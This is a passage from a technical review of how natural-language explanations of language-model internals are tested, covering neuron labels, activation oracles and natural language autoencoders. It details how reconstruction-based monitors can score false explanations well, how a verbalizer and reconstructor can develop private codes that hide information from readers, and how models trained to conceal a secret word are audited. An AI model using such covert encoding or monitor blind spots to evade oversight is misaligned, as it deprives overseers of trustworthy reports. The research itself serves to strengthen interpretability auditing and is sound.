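All of these tests concern the inputs that make a neuron fire, and none measures what the neuron contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Such a description might be perfectly accurate about the inputs and still lead a reader to a false claim about the computation.

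*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found the same problem in 2023. It tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and found high error rates even among the most confident labels and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied. Goodfire's repair test comes closer to measuring an effect on the model, but it tests whether the judge predicted the right strengths, so it would not catch a wrong explanation of what those strengths do.

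Some text may not be scored at all. A system from the research organisation Transluce generates several candidate descriptions for each neuron, scores them by simulation and keeps the best. It then groups neurons that fire together and writes a title for each group. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which uses the system to study ethical reasoning, points out that nobody evaluates the titles against any neuron's activations, so a title could attribute moral reasoning to a group of neurons without affecting any score.

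### Agreement with existing labels

A newer approach replaces the example passages with a trained model. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Google's open model Gemma 3 to write a label from a feature's direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds to an activation. They used labels from Neuronpedia as training targets, after a language model had filtered them by whether the feature's top passages had a coherent pattern, whether the label was specific, and whether the passages consistently supported it.

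The developers report reference agreement, the share of features for which a judge finds that the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. In the best configuration, the figures for features held out of training were:

| Test set | Features | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Met the quality standard used for training | 1,000 | 52.3% |
| Met a stricter standard, drawn from the whole SAE | 1,000 | 56.1% |
| Met the stricter standard, drawn from features that the SAE's own training prioritised | 200 | 80.5% |

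Before training, the same model agreed with Neuronpedia on only 1–3% of features, so it clearly learned something that carries over to new ones. The smallest model, reading a late layer, agreed on 4–11%. The claim that "SAEVerbalizer agrees with the reference 80% of the time" would be true of only one test set in one configuration.

Meng and colleagues state that agreement with Neuronpedia's labels does not establish correctness. Those labels are themselves inferences from example passages. For one feature, the Neuronpedia label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label was "forever". The token with the strongest activation was always "forever", so the new label looks more exact, but a strict judge might count it as a disagreement. Agreement can also make wrong labels look correct, which is more worrying. If Neuronpedia's labels tend to contain a certain kind of invention,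 a model trained on them will learn to reproduce it, and agreement will go up.

The three percentages don't cover features whose top passages have no clear pattern, because the filter removes them. A label-writing model is probably most likely to invent something in those cases.

### Prose written from an analysis tool's output

An explanation can also agree perfectly with its reference because the reference was its only source. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application, ELIA, that uses a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to turn charts and data from several analysis tools into prose for non-specialists. The tools analyze a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2.

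ELIA's automatic checker first has Qwen list the verifiable statements in its own explanation. Software then compares numerical statements, such as "Layer 12 had the highest activation", with the tool's data. For looser statements, such as "Early layers handle syntax", Qwen itself judges whether the data make them plausible, under fixed rules meant to stop it from confirming its own errors. The score leaves out any statement that Qwen fails to list.

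The checker verified 59 of 68 statements about saliency, an estimate of how strongly each input token influenced the output. That is 86.8%, though 68 statements are too few for much precision. It also verified 120 of 125 statements about features in circuit diagrams, or 96%. (The text of the paper mentions "uniformly perfect scores" for the circuit explanations, but its own table gives 96.0–97.8%.)

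These figures measure whether the prose agrees with the tool's output. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one of ELIA's examples, the saliency tool ranks "France" as the most influential token, the prose repeats this, and the checker marks the statement as verified. If the tool had ranked the wrong token first and the prose had repeated that, the checker would have verified it too. ELIA offers two other methods of estimating influence, and their rates were 91.8% and 88.0%. The three methods could rank the tokens differently for the same answer, and the prose about each could still be fully verified.

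Written explanations of circuits describe the model less directly. The features in the diagram belong to a substitute network trained to imitate OLMo's activations, and Qwen wrote their labels based on the tokens that activated them most. The checker can confirm that the feature labelled "identifying JSON syntax" was active, but not that the label is right.

Eidt and Feldhus tested the circuits by switching off the features and paths they had traced, which changed the probability of OLMo's output much more than switching off random ones. This supports the claim that the tool finds components that matter. The prose can't be faithful unless it does, but the test doesn't check individual sentences. They also gave 18 computer science students multiple-choice questions about the analyses, and even novices answered 95% correctly. This shows that the students understood the analyses, but they presumably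 would have understood them even if some of the content had been wrong.

### Questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Like an NLA's verbalizer, it usually starts as a copy of the target model and receives activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. But the oracle's prompt also contains a question, such as "What is the secret word?"

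Anthropic describes three kinds of training data:

- The target receives a system prompt, for example an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the target is inclined to behave. A model that can read the system prompt writes the reference answers.
- The target reads a passage from one of seven classification datasets, and the oracle answers a yes/no question about it, such as whether the passage is positive in tone.
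- The oracle receives an activation from the middle of a text and predicts the words that came before or after it.

Each correct answer comes from a text, not from an independent measurement of what the activation contains. An oracle therefore receives the same score whether the target had worked out the answer or the oracle inferred it from clues. In the developers' example, a target has noticed various things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's belief. In the worst case, they write, oracles "might confabulate plausible guesses".

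To test whether the skill extends beyond the training questions, the researchers applied oracles to four auditing tasks. In one, other researchers had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, so the correct answer is a known fact about the model. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, before anyone added the secret. Oracles still matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could get the target model to reveal its secret.

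This is stronger evidence than a score on questions like those in the training data, because the oracle cannot have memorized the secret. But every target in the secret-word test had a secret word, so the test doesn't measure how often an oracle would name a secret word where none exists. A score for one wording of a question also may not hold for another. "Best method" only means better than the other methods tested. The developers regard 2 out of 5 on their rubric as a good score for recognizing that a model had become misaligned through further training.

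### Whether an explanation helps predict other answers

When a model explains its own answer, there is often no tool output or planted secret to compare the explanation with. Simulatability tests the explanation against the model's later behaviour, because an explanation that reveals how the model works should help someone predict what the model will answer next.

Hong and Roth's prediction test for the word and sentence templates works this way. They also applied it to the models' own explanations, with GPT-5-mini as the predictor. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

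| Model | Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | Justification after the answer | Fluent rewrite of the analysis tool's top evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

One successful case suggests that written reasoning can raise the scores in the first column by supplying facts about the passage, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. The predictor had to guess how a model would answer when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without help, it guessed 1890. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it the predictor correctly switched to "no answer". A careful reader could have supplied that fact without knowing anything about the model.

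Hong and Roth tested this possibility by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the score by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting those of the other two models. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the task, and the remaining 6 points or so are more likely to reflect information specific to Llama.

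An invented claim about the model's reasoning doesn't lower the score if it is irrelevant to the second question or happens to point to the right answer. A correct explanation can also make the prediction worse. In one case the reasoning named El Temür as the supposed killer of a prince, yet the predictor changed its correct answer, El Temür, to "no answer". The score also depends on the predictor used. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from Llama's reasoning was 17.9 points instead of 24.0.

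### Comparing a justification with internal activity

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) searches a model's activations for the concepts that its justification mentions. In one task, the model must name the country of origin of a film's director. For *Persona*, it would normally first identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. After the model answers and justifies its answer, a second language model picks out the director named in the justification. The researchers then use Patchscopes, a technique in which a language model puts activations into words, to describe the first model's activations at the last token of the film's title. They count the justification as faithful if the director's name appears in at least one description.

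For correct answers, faithfulness ranged from 48.4% to 68.8% across three sizes of Gemma 2 and one Mistral model. These percentages exclude most of the models' answers, because only 7–22% were correct. With the largest Gemma, 77.8% of the justifications for correct answers named the right intermediate step, but Patchscopes found that step in the activations only 64.9% of the time. So for at least 12.9% of the correct answers, the justification named the right step but the test found no sign that the model had taken it. The researchers suggest that models may sometimes go straight from the film to the country.

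The test can produce false negatives and false positives. Patchscopes might miss a name that the activations contain, or a language model that receives an activation for *Persona* might supply "Bergman" from its own knowledge. Even a correct detection shows only that the model represented the director, not that it used that representation to reach "Sweden".

For classification, Bhan and colleagues tested justifications against the model's computation. They removed the direction for a concept mentioned in the justification from the model's activations and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. A justification's score is the share of its concepts that mattered in this test. For correct classifications of news stories and legal provisions, average scores were between 53.0% and 96.0%. Scores did not rise steadily with model size. On news, the middle-sized Gemma scored 96.0%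 and the largest scored 74.0%.

This measurement is closer to Šekrst and Geld's definition of faithfulness because it tests the role of a concept in producing the answer. It works only for concepts on a predefined list, and the researchers restricted it to cases in which simple probes could detect every concept. An invented reason in a justification doesn't change the score if it isn't on the list.

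### Training models on the results of experiments

Tests like these can also serve as training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used other interpretability methods to produce reference answers and trained models to predict them. The answers covered three kinds of question: which inputs activate a feature, how replacing an internal activation affects the output, and how removing part of the input affects it.

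The references for features were again Neuronpedia labels. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the labels of 1,550 new features. Copying the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so a model could get much of the 76.2 without being able to explain anything new. The judge that assigned these scores agreed with humans 81.25% of the time.

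The references were also imperfect. In a simulation test, activations simulated from the trained model's labels had an average correlation of 0.451 with the real activations, compared with 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the Neuronpedia labels. The trained model is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with the reference. The simulator isn't fully independent, because the researchers had trained it on Neuronpedia labels.

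The other two kinds of question have references that do not depend on anyone's description, because the researchers carried out the change and recorded the result. To test the effect of removing input, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to state whether the model's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The share of fully correct explanations of Qwen3-8B was:

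| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of its answers did change. Training greatly improved its predictions, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. The comparison with Llama indicates how much a different model can learn to predict with the same training.

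An explanation that claims an influence the hint didn't have counts as an error here, because the explanation has to match what happened when the hint was removed. But the score covers only the kinds of change the researchers trained the explainer on. A model that correctly reports its dependence on "Hint: A" may still give a false account of how it weighed the evidence in a medical question, and the 83.4% score doesn't measure how often that happens. Li and colleagues write that users must always validate such explanations with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high. For the hint questions, anyone with access to the model can do this simply by deleting the hint and asking again.

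## Why a good reconstruction score does not show that the claims are true

In its public introduction to NLAs, Anthropic writes that it considers an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". This tests the text as a whole, so individual sentences can be false as long as the reconstructor still produces roughly the right list of numbers. Outside researchers have tried to find out how false an explanation can be and still score well, some by altering finished explanations and others by training NLAs on false ones.

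### An error that costs nothing

Suppose a verbalizer generates two explanations of the same activation, identical except that "the text mentions Cornell" in one is "the text mentions Berkeley" in the other. The reconstructor turns each into an estimate of the activation. If the two estimates are equally close to the original, both explanations get the same reward, and training does not push the verbalizer toward the true one. If the "Berkeley" explanation happens to produce the closer estimate, training reinforces it whether or not the text mentions Berkeley.

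Let R(z) be the activation that the reconstructor produces from explanation z, and let z′ be the same explanation with one claim changed. The reward depends only on the error ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the original activation. If R(z) = R(z′), both explanations get the same reward, regardless of which is true. Bazzani and Mossing note that an explanation could also satisfy the objective by repeating the input word for word, which would be accurate but useless.

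*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general result. Suppose a working NLA has two extra steps. The first swaps the words "Texas" and "California" in everything the verbalizer writes, and the second swaps them back just before the text enters the reconstructor. The reconstructor receives the same text as before, so FVE doesn't change. But anyone who reads the explanation between the two steps sees the wrong state every time.

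With A for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and s for the swap, the new pair computes R(s⁻¹(s(A(h)))), which equals R(A(h)). The cancellation works for any reversible substitution, however large, so no FVE guarantees that the text is true when read as ordinary English. Denamganaï adds that truth and reconstruction could still be correlated among the NLAs that people actually train. The warm start teaches the verbalizer ordinary English, so experiments are needed to find out whether they are correlated in practice.

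### Recognising an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain the gap by distinguishing identification from description. A sentence can contain enough information to pick out one activation among many and still be wrong about what that activation does. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

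Denamganaï measured both abilities on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, using the NLA that Anthropic's researchers had released for it. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then made up to eight rivals for each by altering one or two claims. A judge read only the NLA's explanation and had to pick the true account. Because the wording of a rival can give it away, Denamganaï also gave the judge an explanation from an unrelated conversation and used that result as a floor:

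gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

With the right explanation, the true account ranked above 61.5% of the altered accounts on average, counting ties as half. With an unrelated explanation, it ranked above 56.3%, so the right explanation achieved (0.615 − 0.563) ÷ (1 − 0.563), or about 12%, of the possible gain. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the figure was 73%. A judge that read the transcript achieved 99.7% on the altered accounts, so the true account was easy to pick out with the transcript. The explanations contained enough information to identify the conversation the model had been processing, but little that helped a reader reject a false detail about it.

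### Flipping one claim at a time

The structural argument leaves open how many claims in a real explanation could change without affecting the reconstruction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this on the same released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the verbalizer on an activation, and calculate how well the reconstructor recovers the activation from the explanation.
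2. Have a language model pick out the specific claims that stand out, such as a name or a place.
3. Replace one of these claims with a false alternative of the same kind and leave everything else as it was.
4. Check that the edit changed only that claim, and discard it otherwise.
5. Run the reconstructor on the edited text and calculate how far the score fell.
6. Call the claim grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold.

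Dingeto used a slightly different score from FVE. It starts from the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. He calculated it after subtracting the average activation, then adjusted for the level that reconstructions reach when compared with the wrong activations:

score = (cosine − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The floor was −0.001, so the adjustment made almost no difference here. The explanations had an average score of 0.84. If changing "Berkeley" to "Stanford" lowered a score from 0.84 to 0.81, the claim would count as grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05, because the drop is 0.03.

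For the 1,517 claims in the audit, the results were:

| Threshold for the drop | Claims grounded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, this is about 32 of 1,517 claims. The other flips barely changed the score, which would look respectable in a developer's report.

Skipping the check on the edits would have changed the result. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of its failures rewrote neighbouring material along with the claim, and these extra changes made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger. The editor he chose, a version of Google's Gemma 4, made valid edits 99.3% of the time. He also estimated how much the score moves when a flip carries no real signal. In 95% of such cases it moved by less than 0.017, just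 below the smallest threshold.

These percentages don't directly measure whether claims are true. A claim counts as grounded if the reconstruction gets worse without it, which can happen even when the claim is false. An ungrounded claim may also be true.

### Why 2% is a lower bound

Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the flip test misses some claims that do correspond to something in the activation. To estimate how much it misses, he ran a control with a topic he knew the activation encoded. He added statements about possible topics to the explanation and ranked the results by reconstruction score. This recovered the right topic only 28% of the time.

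Redundancy probably hides more of them, because the other statements in an explanation can make up for the one that changed.

The activations themselves may also lack the details. Dingeto trained probes to recover facts about the text from single activations. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the probes scored about 18% for the general subject and 6% for specific facts. He considers this threefold gap more reliable evidence than the 2%, since it doesn't depend on the flip test. If the activation doesn't contain the name of the university, the verbalizer is inventing a name where it should have left one out, rather than decoding one incorrectly.

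Reading a later layer would help only a little. Dingeto took 316 false claims with a one-word correct answer and applied the model's final step, which turns activations into candidate next words, to earlier layers. The correct word was among the top 50 candidates 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% of the time near the end of the network. These figures measure what simple tools can extract, and a better tool might find more.

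Someone who wanted to get a false claim past a reconstruction check could also choose one that keeps the score high. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones. In one version of the model, a randomly chosen false word lowered the score by 0.173. When he tried all the available false words and kept the one with the best score, the drop was only 0.022, about 87% smaller.

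### Private codes

Most of the false details in the released NLA's explanations do not seem to affect the reconstruction. In a small synthetic setting where he knew exactly what every activation could contain, Dingeto found false claims that the reconstruction did depend on.

He trained small models on stories made from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He read the activation after the story had mentioned the first three but before it mentioned the last two, so no activation could contain the activity or the ending. He then trained a verbalizer and reconstructor for these models in the usual way, with a warm start on accurate descriptions followed by rewards for reconstruction.

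In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later she would juggle and find a bead. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market carrying a mirror, then went on to paint and found a shell. The explanation scored 0.94. Flipping each word in turn shows what the reconstructor was using, with a drop of 0.05 as the threshold:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | None in this explanation | "market" (drop of 0.10), "mirror" (0.11), "paint" (0.14) |
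| **Not grounded** | "Mia" (0.01) | "shell" (0.00) |

"Paint" caused the largest drop although the story had not yet mentioned any activity, so the word could not have described anything in the activation. The verbalizer was apparently using the slot to pass on other information, much as two people might agree that "market" means "forest". Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found codes in all five runs of standard training. In slots with a code, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

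A reconstructor might rely on a false word because of the word's ordinary meaning. For example, "market" could be close enough in meaning to "forest" to help any reader. To distinguish this from a code shared by the original verbalizer and reconstructor, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the audited verbalizer's output. A word that helps because of its ordinary meaning should still help the new reconstructor, but a code should stop working.

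In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall. The average score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. A third reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different phrasing and a different slot order, gave nearly the same result.

The swap is the more informative part of this audit because it doesn't require knowing what the activation contains. But the setting made codes likely, because every explanation had to fill every slot from a small, fixed vocabulary, even slots the activation held no information about. A verbalizer that can choose its own topics has less need to use a slot for something else, so the sandbox result of five out of five is not an estimate for larger models.

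Dingeto also trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, which learned from real text. Of the words that the verbalizer listed as being in the passage, 48% were grounded at the lowest threshold, but only 6% actually appeared in it. He measured this grounding with only the original reconstructor, so the false words may have been codes or just loosely related to the passage.

### Whether released NLAs use codes

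Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two released NLAs. The test reused the altered accounts but replaced the judge with a reconstructor, which turned the explanation and each account into activations. The account whose activations were closest to the explanation's was chosen. For Qwen's explanations, the gain was 17.8% with the reconstructor from the same NLA and 18.1% with one from an NLA for Gemma-3-12B, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer. The results showed no sign that Qwen's verbalizer and reconstructor shared conventions that helped them tell true accounts from false ones.

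The result for Gemma is harder to interpret. Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, Qwen's reconstructor did better by 18 points. Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. The 12.2-point difference suggests a shared convention, but it may depend more on the wording of the accounts than on their meaning.

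In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, Audrey Anurin gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the loss was equivalent to undoing roughly 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This suggests that the explanations combine shared meanings with private conventions. The part that survived must depend on meanings that both reconstructors share. The loss could come from private conventions or from differences between the models' activations, and the figure alone doesn't separate them.

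The evidence for strong private codes comes from the synthetic models. In the released NLA for Qwen, the more likely problem is that each false detail on its own has little effect on the reconstruction score.

### Training from false explanations

Both kinds of audit examine finished NLAs. Two outside researchers tested more directly whether reconstruction pushes explanations towards the truth, by starting from false explanations and checking whether training corrected them. They used Qwen2.5-7B and the code that Anthropic had released. For the warm start, they instructed Claude to write false statements related to each text. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic.

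A control NLA started from Claude's ordinary summaries. After training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each for plausibility, meaning whether it was true of the text. The judge could give partial credit and skipped claims it couldn't check. The results, whose main figures Denamganaï also reports, were:

| | Started from ordinary summaries | Started from false statements |
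|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

True statements clearly helped at first, when FVE was almost twice as high with ordinary summaries as with false ones. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of that advantage. The false explanations became only slightly more accurate during this training, while the ordinary ones became much less accurate. A developer who reported only the final FVE would make the two NLAs look almost equally good, although one produced about ten times as many plausible claims.

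The invented summaries were still partly true, however, because Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when instructed to invent everything. In the example about textile art, it made up a story about medieval Japanese pottery but correctly gave the last word as "wheat". The researchers suspect that these correct details account for much of the score. When they trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Earlier work on NLAs also found that removing the final paragraph of an explanation made the reconstruction much worse, while removing both of the other paragraphs barely affected it.

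The researchers also suggest that the false statements may have varied with the text in a pattern the reconstructor could learn. If Claude tended to invent Portuguese villages for texts about crafts and Roman harbours for texts about shipping, the reconstructor could use these inventions to infer the subject. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. It also used one fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. The control's low figure of 7.6% should not be applied to the Claude NLAs, for which Anthropic found considerably more true claims using a different judge.

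### The Carthage tests

The same two researchers ran two experiments whose results were more favorable to NLAs. One tested whether the verbalizer might pick up Claude's opinions during the warm start and present them as the target model's. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." to every summary, choosing it because Qwen is very unlikely to hold that view. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably included the sentence in its explanations. Within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared from all the explanations.

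They then made the opinion harder to remove by having Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One summary compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. At the end, the name appeared in 2 of 1,000 explanations, one of them about Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for the city.

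The researchers attribute this to limited space. An explanation in this setup could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information about any particular one. Replacing it with words that vary with the activation improves the score. Reconstruction therefore does protect explanations against one kind of contamination, which is opinions and phrases unrelated to the activation.

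The protection doesn't extend to false statements that vary with the text, because those can help the reconstructor. A bias that appeared only in certain contexts might survive for the same reason. If Claude's summaries mentioned deception whenever a text contained a contradiction, the word would help identify texts with contradictions, whether or not the target model was thinking of deceiving anyone. Neither Carthage test covers this kind of error, which is closer to what an auditor would worry about.

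### Which words carry the score

Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score depends on an explanation's general meaning. The evidence comes from both the flips and larger changes to the text. Paraphrasing an explanation left 89% of its score and replacing words with synonyms left 83%, but masking the content words left only 4%.

A study posted on the forum LessWrong seems to show the opposite. Its author trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B, and a judge found that about 90% of the specific claims were not supported by the input text. He then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways and measured the change in FVE, keeping the reconstructor fixed. Swapping the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same category lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Changing the topics and style while keeping those specifics lowered it by only 0.072.

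One explanation mentioned Bing Maps and Redmond, Washington. Replacing them with a payment service and Austin lowered the reconstruction score by 0.89. Keeping the names but describing the text as financial accounting instead of geographical technology lowered the score by only 0.003.

Different models are unlikely to be the reason for the conflict. The forum study repeated its test on NLAs that Anthropic had released and found an even larger gap, with losses of 0.394 for specifics and 0.103 for abstract content. The difference in measures matters somewhat more. If rebuilt activations vary around the average about as much as the originals do, an FVE can be estimated from the cosine c that Dingeto used:

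FVE ≈ 2c − 1

A score of 0.84 then corresponds to an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.71 that the forum study measured for the released NLAs. Under the same assumption, any drop is about twice as large in FVE as on Dingeto's scale. The difference in scale accounts for a factor of two at most, and it can't explain why swapping names lowered the score more than changing the topic did, since the forum study measured both drops in FVE.

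The number of changes per edit probably accounts for much more. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the forum study replaced all the specifics together. The loss of 0.394 in FVE would be about 0.20 on Dingeto's scale. If an explanation contained ten names and quotations, and each contributed slightly less than 0.02, swapping them all would cost about 0.20, but the flip test would count none of them as grounded. (This assumes that the effects simply add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

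Dingeto's other experiments fit this account. In the synthetic stories, where an explanation makes only five claims, flipping one false word lowered the score by 0.10 or more. On Pythia-160M, where explanations name only a few words, a random false word lowered it by 0.173. The edits he discarded also support the account, since changing somewhat more than one claim made grounding look seven times as common.

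The two studies also divide the text differently. "Bing Maps" is a specific name, but it also indicates that the subject is maps, so replacing it with a payment service changes the subject too. Describing the passage as accounting doesn't fully hide the subject if the name stays. In the forum study, then, the names may have conveyed the gist. Dingeto's larger changes don't separate names from gist either, because a paraphrase normally keeps both and masking content words removes both. His evidence that gist matters more therefore comes mainly from the flips and the probes.

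The forum study counted quotations as specifics. Quotations often contain the last words of the input, which matter a great deal for reconstruction, so some of the loss from swapping specifics may come from swapping correct quotations of the ending rather than invented names.

An experiment on one set of explanations could settle most of this. A researcher would swap one name, then two, then all of them, first for names from the same subject (Bing Maps for Google Maps) and then for names from another subject, treating quoted endings as a separate group. If swapping every name for one from the same subject lowers the reconstruction score only a little, the names matter mainly as clues to the gist. If the score drops a lot, the reconstructor depends on the exact names, and repeating the test with an independent reconstructor would show whether that dependence is specific to the original one.

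The two studies agree that the score doesn't separate true details from false ones. Dingeto found that most details could change without much effect on the score. The forum study found that details which are mostly false help the reconstructor considerably. In that study, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but judges preferred the explanations from after training to those from before only 54.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Adding a reward for names and numbers that occur in the input made these details more accurate but hardly changed FVE.

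### The developers' reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording explanations lowers FVE only slightly, and that removing true claims worsens reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. Both findings count against a pessimistic view of reconstruction scores.

Outside tests, including Dingeto's result for paraphrases, support the finding about rewording. Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite 60 explanations from the Qwen NLA. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction from a different conversation's explanation. About 5% of rewrites moved it more than 25% of the way, although a judge had found no change in meaning, and nothing in the text indicated which rewrites would do this. Still, the reconstructor generally uses the ordinary meanings of words. But a good paraphrase would also preserve a code made of false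 facts, such as "market" for "forest".

The finding about averages is also compatible with Dingeto's audit. Suppose that changing a true claim lowers the score by 0.010 on average and changing a false one lowers it by 0.005. True claims would then matter twice as much on average, but almost every individual claim would fall below the 0.02 threshold. That difference could help a developer compare two training methods across thousands of explanations. An auditor with one explanation that names Berkeley would still have to check the transcript or, if the claim is about the model's intentions, find evidence outside the NLA. Dingeto's audit also concerns an NLA for a small open model, whereas the developers measured averages on Anthropic's unreleased NLAs for Claude. Until someone can test those NLAs by flipping claims, the share of grounded claims in the explanations that Anthropic uses for its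 own audits will remain unknown.

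## How to check that an explanation comes from the model's internals

An explainer (the model that wrote the explanation) can make a true claim by guessing well. For example, it might recover only the words "United States" from an activation and correctly add the dollar from general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) uses the term "text inversion" for answering from text that the explainer has reconstructed from an activation. Flipping claims one at a time doesn't reveal whether a claim was guessed, since a claim can matter to the reconstruction however the explainer arrived at it.

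A tester can learn more by running a series of controls, each of which removes something the explainer might depend on. The easiest control requires only the transcript, so it makes sense to run it first.

### An explainer that sees only the text

An input-only baseline is an explainer that receives the model's input text but none of its activations. The tester asks it the same questions as the method under test and scores its answers the same way. If the baseline does as well, the reported score is no evidence that the method reads anything inside the model, although it might.

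Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using a benchmark on which earlier researchers had evaluated such methods. They call information "privileged" if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The benchmark has six kinds of question, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens.

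They tested two methods, using one copy of a model as the target and another as the explainer. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an untrained copy. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, trains the copy to answer questions and gives it the activations of all the tokens. The average accuracy was:

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
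| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

On Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' positions (66% against 59%) and significantly worse on the countries that foods come from (45% against 58%). The scoring gave the activation methods some advantage. Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the explainer and was marked correct if any of them was right, while the text-only model tended to give long answers that might not state the answer within 20 tokens.

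Li and colleagues then tested whether an explainer could succeed by text inversion. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction alone. When the reconstruction used the activations of all tokens, this method averaged 64% over the six kinds of question, the same as LIT. This doesn't prove that LIT works by reconstructing the text, but reconstruction would be enough to explain its score.

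The baseline is harder to match when the question is about the model's reasoning. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) examined about 2,300 points at which Qwen3-32B changed course while solving arithmetic problems, and asked an activation oracle why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone left about 5%.

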